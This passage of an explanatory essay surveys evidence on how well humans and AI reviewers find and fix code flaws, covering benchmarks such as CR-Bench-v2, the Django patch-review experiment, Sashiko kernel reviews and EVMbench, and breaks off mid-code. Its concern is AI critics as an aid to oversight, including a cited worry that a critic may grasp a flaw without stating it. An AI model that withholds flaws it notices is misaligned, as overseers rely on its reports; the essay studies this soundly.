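In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether developers notice improper input validation, a flaw the researchers describe as easy to detect and fix. Developers first reviewed the code without being told about the flaw. The researchers then warned those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) still couldn't find it.

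The developers already knew from the warning that the code had a flaw, but many still couldn't locate it. An AI critic that only flags code as insecure could leave its human supervisor in the same position.

In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 developers to review code with two other kinds of vulnerability: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method. One group received no special instructions, and a second was asked to focus on security. A third group also received a general security checklist, and a fourth received a shorter one written for the code under review.

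Developers who were asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those who weren't. Adding either of two checklists to that instruction produced no significant further improvement. Many developers who didn't get the instruction probably knew enough to find the flaws but weren't looking for them, so low recall in an ordinary review doesn't always mean that the reviewer lacks ability.

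However, a reviewer who looks mainly for security flaws may miss other bugs, much as the developers who read tests first noticed fewer maintainability problems. Telling reviewers to look for security flaws could also lead to more false alarms on safe code. An experiment in which every change contains a vulnerability can't measure this well.

### When people understand a bug but fix it wrongly

To test Claim 3, that finding a flaw is easier than fixing it, researchers have to record whether someone found the cause of a bug and, separately, whether their repair was correct. Records from large projects rarely show both. At Mozilla, 2,825 of the 44,595 changes that Kononenko and colleagues collected, or 6.3%, undid earlier changes. Some of those earlier changes were presumably faulty bug fixes, but others would have added features. The 54% figure has the same problem, and neither figure shows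 whether the programmer had understood the original bug.

The best direct evidence comes from *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), for which Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues hired 11 professional software engineers and one researcher to work on 27 real bugs in two widely used programs, find and grep. The programs had about 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code, which the participants hadn't seen before. For each bug, participants received a short report and a test that failed because of it, and had to point out the faulty code, explain the cause and write a patch.

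One bug affected a search for files by age. A user who asked find for files less than two days old got a file that was exactly two days old instead. The relevant part of the command was:

```
-mtime -2      the minus sign means "less than"
```

The program read this setting twice. The first time, it read the minus sign and moved its position forward one character. The second time, it started at the 2, found no sign and interpreted the setting as a request for files exactly two days old. One correct repair was to move the position back after the first reading.

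An incorrect patch moved the position back only when the sign was a minus. This made the failing test pass, but a search for files more than two days old, written with a plus sign, was still broken. Someone who correctly understood why the original search failed could still write this patch by overlooking another case with the same cause.

On average, about 85% of participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug, and the researchers treated that diagnosis as correct. For most bugs, more than three quarters of participants independently named the same piece of code as part of the explanation.

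Their patches were less reliable. Of the 290 they submitted, 282 (97%) made the failing test pass, but only 182 (63%) survived a careful review by the researchers. In other words, 100 of the 282 plausible patches were wrong. The researchers rejected a patch only if they could give a reason, and they found 108 incorrect patches in all:

| What was wrong with the patch | Number of patches |
|---|---|
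| It broke something that had worked before. | 60 |
| It fixed only part of the bug. | 22 |
| It hid the symptom without removing the cause. | 19 |
| It changed something that should have been left alone, such as another developer's library. | 7 |

More than half of the incorrect patches damaged other behavior, which illustrates the extra burden of repair described earlier.

Yet participants rated diagnosis as harder than repair. They spent an average of 32 minutes diagnosing each bug and 16 minutes patching it. Three of the four bugs they found hardest to diagnose needed only a one-line change. For one of the four, however, the original developer's patch added 80 lines and deleted 30, and only one participant repaired the bug correctly.

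In *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, Hirsch surveyed 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed. They too found locating a bug harder than reproducing or fixing it. The survey left out bugs that programmers located but failed to fix, so it probably makes repair look easier than it is. Programmers may also have counted some bugs as fixed when their patches were wrong. In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, participants who judged patches by the test alone would have accepted 97% of them.

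Böhme and colleagues don't report how many people had both a correct diagnosis and an incorrect patch, but their totals set limits on the answer. If 85% of attempts had a correct diagnosis and 63% had a correct patch, then the share with a correct diagnosis but no correct patch must be at least

$$85\%-63\%=22\%$$

even if everyone who wrote a correct patch also had the correct diagnosis. It can't be more than 37%, the share of patches that were wrong. So roughly a quarter to two fifths of the correct diagnoses came without a correct repair.

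This estimate is approximate because the 85% is an average across bugs, while the 63% covers only the patches that participants submitted. Twelve people working on 27 bugs could have submitted 324 patches, and the 34 they didn't submit may include more failed repairs. Participants also aimed to spend only about 45 minutes on each bug, and some might have corrected a bad patch if shown a test it failed. The experiment measures how often people who understood a bug submitted a wrong fix, which probably overstates how often they were unable to write a correct one.

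The participants also had a failing test from the start, so they already knew there was a bug. The developers in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues had no failing test and found only about a third of the bugs, though they also spent much less time and worked on different code. Finding the flaw seems to be the main obstacle for people in an ordinary review, where nobody has yet seen the program fail. Once they have a failing test and enough time to study it, they usually find the cause and make more of their mistakes in the repair.

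## What AI code reviewers catch, miss and wrongly report

The best AI reviewers in recent tests found between a third and nearly three quarters of the known bugs. The range is wide partly because models improved quickly during 2026 and partly because the tests differed in what the reviewer could see and what counted as finding a bug. The rate of false alarms varies even more. They are fairly rare when an AI judges one finished patch and common when it searches a large program for security flaws.

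### Known bugs in past changes

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 known defects in 11 open-source Python projects. They took bugs that developers had already fixed and traced each one to the pull request that had apparently introduced it. Each AI reviewer then reviewed that pull request, and three other AI models judged whether any of its comments identified the bug.

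The researchers compared nine systems. Eight of them came from testing four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B), each with a single review and with a review that the model then criticised and revised. The ninth was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did best. When they revised their reviews, each found about 33% of the bugs, including nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

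These figures probably understate what AI reviewers can do now. The first eight systems couldn't run code or use other tools, and much stronger models have come out since. The researchers may also have matched some bugs with the wrong pull request, since tracing fixes through a project's history is error-prone. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in a similar way in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, and the AI model they used to check the results rejected 432 of 1,168 matches.

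Yang and colleagues used newer models and a larger set of bugs, 1,000 in all, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the team accepted the change, and people discovered the other half later. The AI reviewers could search the whole codebase and run code. Each ranked its comments by severity, and a bug counted as found if one of the top five comments identified it:

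| Model | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that people discovered later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

Overall, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model available five months earlier, found 47.7%. Both studies included GPT-5-mini, which found about a third of the later-discovered bugs in each, although it had tools in only one. The two sets of bugs are different, but GPT-5-mini's similar results suggest that better models account for much of the improvement.

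The 64.2% is the most encouraging figure for oversight, because human reviewers had presumably missed all of those bugs. If people catch half of the bugs and the AI catches 64.2% of the rest, together they catch

$$0.5+0.5\times0.642=82.1\%$$

Yang and colleagues give the same figure for people and AI combined. But they chose equal numbers of the two kinds of bug, so the human half of the sum partly reflects that choice. The test also leaves out any bug nobody has discovered yet, and it measures only recall. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the researchers didn't count how many of the comments that matched none of the test's bugs were right.

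### Reading the right file and missing the bug

When AI reviewers in this study missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, reviewers opened that file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%.

A reviewer of a pull request starts with a list of changed files, which removes most of the search, but the models still often failed to recognise the fault. This complicates the argument that flaws are hard to find because there is so much code to search. The bugs the models missed often depended on something outside the change, such as how the rest of the program behaves or what an external library does. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines alone.

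The models sometimes relied on the author's description of the code when it was wrong. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition didn't do what it was supposed to do according to a code comment and the pull request description, and every model approved it. Running the code might have exposed the mistake, but the models spent only 8% of their turns running anything. Claude Opus 5 ran code more often than the GPT models, which helped it find a few bugs that the others missed. In one case, it installed the necessary development tools and proved that a file was missing from the finished program.

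Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 bugs from two very large private codebases. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code, and perhaps the fixes, during training. A company that relies on published scores could therefore overestimate how well an AI reviewer will perform on its own code.

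### Turning human reviews into tests

Another way to evaluate an AI reviewer is to check whether it raises the problems that human reviewers raised. This is hard because two people can describe the same bug in completely different words. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing the wording by turning human comments into tests.

The researchers began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and used a language model to remove questions, praise and anything else that a test couldn't check. For each remaining comment, a model wrote a test that had to fail on the code the reviewer had criticised and pass on the code after its author had addressed the comment. The researchers then gave a coding agent the human comment, but not the test, and kept the test only if the agent's revision passed it. This left 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

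In one example, a function was supposed to check whether a chat program's keyboard layout was valid. A human reviewer noticed that it would crash on the input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. The test calls the function with `[1]` and passes if it returns `False`. To score an AI reviewer, the researchers gave its comments to the same coding agent and ran the test on the revised code. OpenAI's Codex had described the problem in its own words, the agent corrected the code, and the test passed.

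Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin Review 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Between them, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. The human comments passed every test, but only because the researchers had discarded those that failed.

An AI reviewer could notice a flaw and still fail the test for it, so the low scores don't mean that the reviewers overlooked everything else. In one pull request, a human reviewer objected that a database field was limited to 200 characters and asked for a field type with no such limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a weaker fix, raising the limit to 400 characters. It failed the test, which searched the code for the name of the type the human had asked for.

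In total, 82% of the tests inspect the program's text in this way instead of running it. On the 42 tests that do run the program, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1%, and Devin Review passed 31.0%. So the AI reviewers missed most of the human reviewers' concerns even when the tests allowed for different solutions. Claude Code made about four times as many comments as Codex to reach the same score on these tests.

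The AI reviewers commented more often than human reviewers did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last three depend on a project's own habits, which are seldom written down.

### Useful comments and missed bugs

Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to read 92 of the AI comments, and the two judged 84% of them useful. The AI reviewers had passed only 20% to 32% of the tests. The gap is wider in *CR-Bench-v2*, where Pereira and colleagues classed 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist as useful, although it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

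There is no contradiction in this. Pereira and colleagues count a comment as useful if it identifies the known bug or makes any other valid point, for example about speed or style. A reviewer can therefore be useful most of the time without finding the bug that matters. Three invented reviewers show how far apart the measures can be. Each reviews 10 changes, and every change contains one serious bug:

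| | Cautious reviewer | Helpful reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bugs found | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Other valid suggestions | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong comments | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| Usefulness | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Precision, counting only serious bugs | 100% | 5% | 20% |
| Recall | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The cautious and suspicious reviewers show the usual trade-off between precision and recall. Programmers might like the helpful reviewer, whose suggestions are mostly sound, and never notice that it missed nine bugs, because they have no easy way to see which comments it should have made.

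This also limits what a company can learn from how its programmers respond. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan and colleagues, 2025), an industrial study cited by Yang and colleagues, covered 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong, unnecessary or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Such figures help a company decide whether a tool is worth its programmers' time, but they don't measure recall. Concern for programmers' time is also why OpenAI favours precision in its deployed critic.

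Usefulness is also partly a matter of opinion. Of the three AI judges in *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems the highest usefulness scores and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave them the lowest. When three experienced developers labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The AI judges differed somewhat even on the narrower question of whether a comment identifies one particular bug.

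### Patches that pass their tests but are wrong

An overseer often needs a verdict on a change as well as comments about it. In their Django experiment, Shen and colleagues measured such verdicts on 90 patches. By the experiment's stricter standard, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read and run the code and write their own tests, but had no internet access.

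| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

Each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort level. All three did better with more effort, although Sonnet's improvement was not statistically significant on the study's main test. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. Haiku improved from low to medium and again from medium to high. At high effort, it caught almost as many wrong patches as Opus did at medium, for about 8% of the cost. The researchers registered their plan for Opus in advance but chose the main tests for Sonnet and Haiku after collecting the data, so those comparisons are more tentative.

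A correct verdict could be a lucky guess, so the researchers also checked the reviewer's reasons. In 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, the reviewer identified the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 23 it identified part of the defect.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its feedback. Across all 495 reviews of wrong patches, the models named the defect in 257 (52%) but rejected the patch in only 205 (41%). Saunders and colleagues worried that a critic might have some grasp of a flaw and not put it into words. These models often did describe the flaw, but an overseer who read only the verdict would have missed it. AI models classified the reviews and no person checked the results, so the exact counts are uncertain.

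Some of these approvals may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the stricter test may require more than the original request did. At medium effort, Opus accepted 17 of those 32 patches, but only 1 of the 6 where the request clearly required the tested behaviour. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate. Without the 32 disputed patches, the sample is also too small to show that more effort helps.

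The nine combinations rejected correct patches 27 times, but most of these false alarms described real defects. In 18 of them, the official fix has the same defect, and in 5 the defect was outside the scope of the request. Only one rejection rested on a defect that clearly doesn't occur. A person reading these reports would often have learned something true about the program, but not a good reason to reject the patch.

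Knowing the official fix didn't seem to help Opus reject wrong patches. Shen and colleagues asked it to write the official fixes from the requests, without seeing the code, and it reproduced some of them completely, presumably from its training data. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for requests whose fix it reproduced completely, compared with 27% for requests whose fix it recalled only in part. It may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking what the code did, or requests with well-remembered fixes may be harder to review.

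### What a verdict is worth in 100 changes

Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written changes are wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews them all at medium effort. In the Django experiment it accepted 26 of 55 wrong patches (47.3%) and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones (5.7%). At those rates, the average result would be:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 10.5 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Correct changes | 4.6 | 75.4 | 80 |
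| Total | 15.1 | 84.9 | 100 |

A rejection is right about 70% of the time (10.5 out of 15.1), and an acceptance about 89% of the time (75.4 out of 84.9). A rejection adds more information, even though it is right less often. Before the review, any change had a 20% chance of being wrong. A rejection raises that chance to 70%, while an acceptance lowers it only to 11%.

Someone who rechecks the 15 rejected changes will find 10 or 11 that are actually faulty. To find the other 9 or 10 faulty changes, they would have to recheck all 85 accepted ones.

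The value of each verdict also depends on how many changes are wrong to begin with:

| Wrong changes in every 100 | Chance that a rejection is right | Chance that an acceptance is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 97% |
| 20 | 70% | 89% |
| 50 | 90% | 67% |

The same reviewer would seem unreliable to a careful team, because two thirds of its rejections would be mistaken. A careless team would find nine in ten rejections justified and think the reviewer very accurate. But the careless team would be in more danger, since a third of the changes it accepted would be wrong.

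A weaker reviewer's verdicts can be nearly useless. At medium effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 64% of the wrong patches and rejected 20% of the correct ones. If 20 of every 100 patches were wrong, only 31% of its rejections and 83% of its acceptances would be right. Accepting every patch without review would be right 80% of the time.

These calculations are uncertain because the experiment was small. Opus raised false alarms on 2 of 35 correct patches, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. In the example with 20 wrong changes, a rejection could then be right anywhere from 41% to 89% of the time. Excluding the disputed patches makes less difference. Opus at medium effort then accepted 9 of 23 wrong patches, or 39%, and an acceptance in the example would be right 91% of the time instead of 89%.

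### A security flaw that did not exist

The reviewers in the Django experiment checked each patch against a specific request. An AI that searches a large program for any security flaw has a much more open task, and it can produce convincing reports of flaws that aren't there. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month of such searches in widely used software. Later checks, mostly by other AI agents, rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected flaws.

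The most striking mistake concerned OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use. Agarwal reports that more than 80 AI agents wrongly agreed that its code for decrypting messages had a serious flaw. They included all ten agents assigned to check the finding.

The supposed flaw was a padding oracle. Some encrypted messages contain padding, extra bytes that must follow a set pattern. If a program responds differently when the padding is valid, an attacker can send it thousands of altered messages and use the responses to work out a secret. The agents reasoned that OpenSSL would recover the real key to a message only if the padding was valid, and that an attacker could tell whether it had.

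Their reasoning holds only for the original message. An altered message that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key, which then fails a later check in the same way as a message with invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing. Another agent, which started without the earlier discussion, confirmed this by compiling OpenSSL and running three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical results.

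The agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously dismissing a real flaw in another library, lcms2, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent told to look for a better attack then found a 4.8-kilobyte input that worked, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

One person ran all of these searches and kept changing the method, so Agarwal's figures are a poor guide to how often AI agents make such mistakes. The OpenSSL case is still a clear example of reviewers sharing a false assumption, and running the program gave evidence that didn't depend on that assumption.

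### What false alarms cost

Somebody has to investigate a convincing report before dismissing it. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. According to Agarwal, they closed this programme permanently after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, the company HackerOne paused a similar programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, because AI had led to more submissions than people could sort through.

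When 5% of reports are real, there are 19 unfounded reports for every real one. The people who sent these reports had a chance of payment and little to lose by being wrong, so the 5% figure doesn't measure the precision of a well-designed critic. But it shows how an overwhelmed team can stop accepting reports altogether and lose the real ones too.

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much time developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spent on false alarms from a static analysis tool, a conventional program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Of 433 alarms, 328 were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm, so the false ones in this sample would have taken 55 to 109 hours.

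The best method combined language models with further analysis of which paths through the program were possible. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, which would leave between 7 and 20 of the 328, while keeping most of the real bugs. The alarms covered only three common kinds of bug, such as dividing by zero, and each alarm identified a specific line and problem. Checking such a narrow claim is easier than reviewing a change without knowing what might be wrong.

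### Reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers

The Linux kernel is the site of one of the largest public trials of AI review. Google maintains an AI reviewer called Sashiko that examines proposed changes to the kernel and emails its comments to the developers. According to its documentation, Sashiko running Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on the 1,000 most recent changes marked as fixes. Sashiko's developers add that this is in some sense better than human reviewers, who had missed all of those bugs.

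That comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. The test includes only bugs they missed, so they would score zero no matter how many others they had caught. The result suggests instead that Sashiko can add to human review, as does Claude Opus 5's 64.2% on later-discovered bugs.

Sashiko's error rate is less certain. Its documentation puts false alarms below 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 16 of 48 reviews were incorrect.

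Some of the disagreement comes from whether people count reviews or comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes an argument between two kernel developers. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory for changes to memory management, said that about 60% of them found real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews, not of comments. Suppose 100 reviews contain three comments each, and 60 of them include exactly one correct comment while the other 40 include none. Then 60% of the reviews found a bug, but only 60 of the 300 comments, or 20%, were right.

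Wu and colleagues examined a month of Sashiko's emailed reports and found that developers replied to 21.2% and confirmed the bug in 9.3%. An unanswered report isn't necessarily wrong. The developer may not have had time to check it. Sashiko explains why the code might fail but doesn't supply a program that triggers the failure. Writing one can take hours, because the bug may appear only with particular settings, devices or timing.

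Wu and colleagues built a system called ReproCue to write these programs. One AI agent writes a program that should trigger the reported bug, and another builds a version of the kernel in which the program can run. Both follow procedures that the researchers derived from 317 successful reproductions of older bugs. When an attempt fails, these procedures determine whether to change the program or the kernel. ReproCue produced a working demonstration for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reports, at an average of 21 cents per report.

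The researchers sent the 49 demonstrations to the kernel developers, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34. That is a confirmation rate of 69.4%, compared with 9.3% for Sashiko's written reports. But ReproCue had already shown that a crash like the one described could happen in all 49 cases, so this group contained far fewer false alarms than an ordinary batch. The reply rate, which rose from 21.2% to 71.4%, is better evidence than the confirmation rate that a demonstration gets a developer's attention.

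Even so, demonstrating a bug may not be enough to get developers to respond. Syzbot, an older system, runs the kernel on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports the crashes. The crashes were real, yet developers replied to only 19.5% of its reports. ReproCue's demonstrations may have done better partly because they came during an ongoing discussion of a particular change.

About half of the 51 reports without a demonstration may also have been correct. When Wu and colleagues tried ReproCue on 100 older bugs known to be real, it reproduced 64. If it succeeds equally often on real bugs in Sashiko's reports, its 49 successes imply that about 77 (49/0.64) of the 100 reports were correct, 28 more than ReproCue demonstrated. This estimate is rough because recently reported bugs could be harder or easier to trigger. A developer who ignored every report without a working demonstration would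 avoid most false alarms but also miss many real bugs.

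## Whether a working fix follows once an AI has found the flaw

An AI that has located a flaw in a short program can usually fix it too, but results on real software are much more mixed. Agents told about a flaw in advance repaired nine tenths of the cases in some benchmarks and only about a quarter in another. The rates differ partly because some benchmarks check repairs more strictly than others.

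### What happens when a critic must also supply a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, compared three ways of asking a model whether a program meets a written requirement. The model answered only yes or no, added an explanation, or added both an explanation and a corrected program whenever it said no. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program.

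Most of the models were more likely to reject a program when they had to justify their verdict. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to explain the verdict and fix any errors. Jin and Chen found that in about half of these false alarms, the model claimed a mistake in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement it had made up.

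Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked whether the programs labelled correct really were correct. Many of the labels were unreliable. In one set of tasks, the test code never ran its own checks, so it had passed 252 faulty programs. Even after an audit with better tests, Farrag found real defects in 79 programs that the audit had accepted as correct. The table shows how often the models rejected programs labelled correct:

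| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop from 60.7% to 20.3% came from the newer models and other changes in the set-up, not from the audit, since both figures use the original labels. Better labels explain much of the further drop to 5.9%, because many rejections that had counted as false alarms were correct. The 5.9% may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

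With the corrected labels, asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false alarm rate, but only by about 2 percentage points, and it also gave the programmer a diagnosis to check and a repair to try. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, then at Farrag's rates the models would reject 9.9 of the faulty programs and 5.3 of the correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be mistaken.

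### Located flaws that stayed unrepaired

Jin and Chen found that explanations of faulty programs nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong answer, but matched the benchmark's label for the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases. A mismatch does not always mean that the model misunderstood the fault. In one of their examples, a function for counting the digits of a number kept looping until the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty stopping condition but called it missing logic, whereas the benchmark labelled it a misused value. The explanation counted as a mismatch, although a programmer could have fixed the bug from it.

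Farrag checked more directly whether the explanation identified the change that had made the program faulty. AI judges compared the explanations with the correct programs, without seeing the proposed fixes, and found that 99.5% of the explanations in 3,643 correct rejections identified the fault. They also judged all 120 control examples correctly, including explanations that pointed to the wrong line. Farrag then ran the fixes, and 93.1% passed the tests.

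These two figures narrowly limit how many flaws the models located but failed to repair. Even if every successful fix came with a correct explanation, the share must be at least

$$99.5\%-93.1\%=6.4\%$$

The models located a flaw but failed to repair it in at most 6.9% of cases, or about one in 15, because 6.9% of the fixes failed. On the tasks with the most thorough tests, the models still located about 99% of the flaws, but only 85.1% of the fixes passed, so about one located flaw in seven remained unrepaired.

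This is good evidence that an AI can find a flaw and fail to fix it, because the same model wrote the explanation and the fix in the same answer. The opposite outcome, a working fix with an explanation that missed the fault, was much rarer and occurred in at most 0.5% of the reviews.

But a failed fix doesn't show that the repair was beyond the model. The models had one attempt at each fix and couldn't run it. Some might have succeeded after seeing a failing test. The engineers hired by Böhme and colleagues could run a failing test, but only 63% of their patches were correct. However, they worked on much larger programs.

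The programs were also far easier to search than real software, because each was a short function and most of the faults were small planted changes. In *CR-Bench-v2*, where the models reviewed real pull requests, the best systems found only about a third of the bugs.

### Using the fix to test the complaint

A proposed fix can also help show whether the critic's complaint was justified. Suppose a critic rejects a correct function that finds the largest number in a list, and offers a rewritten version. If both versions return the same answers on every input tested, the complaint was probably wrong.

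Jin and Chen turned this idea into an automatic check, which they call a fix-guided verification filter. It runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o, and then acts on the result:

| Result | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass and give the same outputs. | It overturns the rejection, because the fix was unnecessary. |
| The original passes and the fix fails. | It overturns the rejection, because the fix made things worse. |
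| The original fails and the fix passes. | It keeps the rejection. |
| Both versions fail. | It asks the model to judge again, up to twice, and otherwise keeps the rejection. |

With the filter, the average rate of false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on one set of tasks, from 69.0% to 28.9% on another and from 51.0% to 24.0% on the third. Most of the models accepted faulty programs slightly more often, because a real repair can look unnecessary when the tests miss the bug.

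The filter used the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good would have less need for a critic. Farrag therefore ran the filter again with only the examples printed in each requirement, which any reviewer could use. It worked about as well, with false rejections falling from 12.5% to 8.6%, the same as with the benchmark's tests.

The filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. In another 82 cases, the original program and the fix gave different answers to some input. Farrag checked these inputs against the written requirements and found that the program should have handled 64 of them. The requirements supported the fix's answer for 57 of those and the original's for only 2. These supposed false alarms were mostly real bugs, involving cases such as very large whole numbers or repeated values in a list.

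Comparing a program with its proposed fix can reveal an input that demonstrates the flaw, even when the critic hasn't supplied one. If the two versions produce different outputs for the same input, a person can focus on deciding which output is correct.

Telling the critic how the program performed on the printed examples helped less. It reduced false rejections by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels and by 0.4 points on the corrected ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The disputed behaviour often involved unusual inputs that the examples didn't cover.

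Letting the critic run code didn't solve the problem either. Farrag allowed OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, to run the programs it reviewed. Codex rejected all 157 faulty programs in that part of the study, but also 26 of the 143 that the audit had accepted as correct. It ran code in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run showed that the fix worked on the chosen input, but gave no evidence that the original program had failed.

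### Edits that broke working code

Some of the unnecessary fixes broke working programs. When the models rejected a program labelled correct and rewrote it, 17.5% of the rewrites failed the tests or didn't run. Leaving out the programs that turned out to be defective raised the figure to 28.9%, or 35 of 121 edits. Because those edits covered only 57 programs, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 44%.

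Applying every fix automatically therefore makes sense only if enough of the code is faulty. With 10 faulty programs in 100, Farrag's rates imply about 9.2 successful repairs, but the models would also edit 5.3 correct programs and break about 1.5 of them. With 1 faulty program in 100, they would repair 0.9 programs and break about 1.7, leaving the code worse overall.

The main risk is applying an edit before checking the complaint behind it. A person can prevent most of these harmful edits by first checking whether the original program fails on a valid input. An overseer who checks only whether the new version looks reasonable could easily accept them.

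### Two benchmarks where finding was harder

Several security benchmarks score finding and patching separately, so the two skills can be compared on real software. OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released one of these benchmarks, EVMbench, in February 2026 (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*). It contains 120 vulnerabilities that human auditors found in competitions. All are in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically.

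The best agent in the original evaluation found 45.6% of the vulnerabilities. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken, it patched 90.2% of the cases. OpenAI and its partners concluded that discovery, not repair, was the main bottleneck. If an agent with both success rates faced 100 flaws, it would miss about 54 and find but fail to repair another 4 or 5, assuming that the flaws it finds are no harder or easier to fix than the others.

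Peng and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but the five agents asked to exploit them made no profitable attacks in 110 attempts. However, this result is about attacking contracts, and they didn't test patching. It shows that an agent may identify a flaw without being able to demonstrate it, although a profitable attack is much harder to produce than a failing test.

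Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents had to find a vulnerability and write a working attack on it, attack a vulnerability that the researchers described, or patch one that they described. Each agent had up to three attempts. The results for five of the eight agents show how much depended on the task and the tools:

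| Agent | Found and attacked a flaw | Attacked a described flaw | Patched a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Simple agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

Codex with o3 had a success rate about seven times as high on patching as on finding, but the finding task also required a working attack. The agent produced one for only 47.5% of the flaws even with a full description, so it may have noticed flaws that it couldn't exploit. The fairest way to isolate the search is to compare the two attack tasks, which required much the same output but gave the agent different information. Knowing the flaw raised its success rate from 12.5% to 47.5%.

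The description could also give away most of the repair. One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete a project belonging to another organisation. The program deleted whichever project matched the requested number:

```sql
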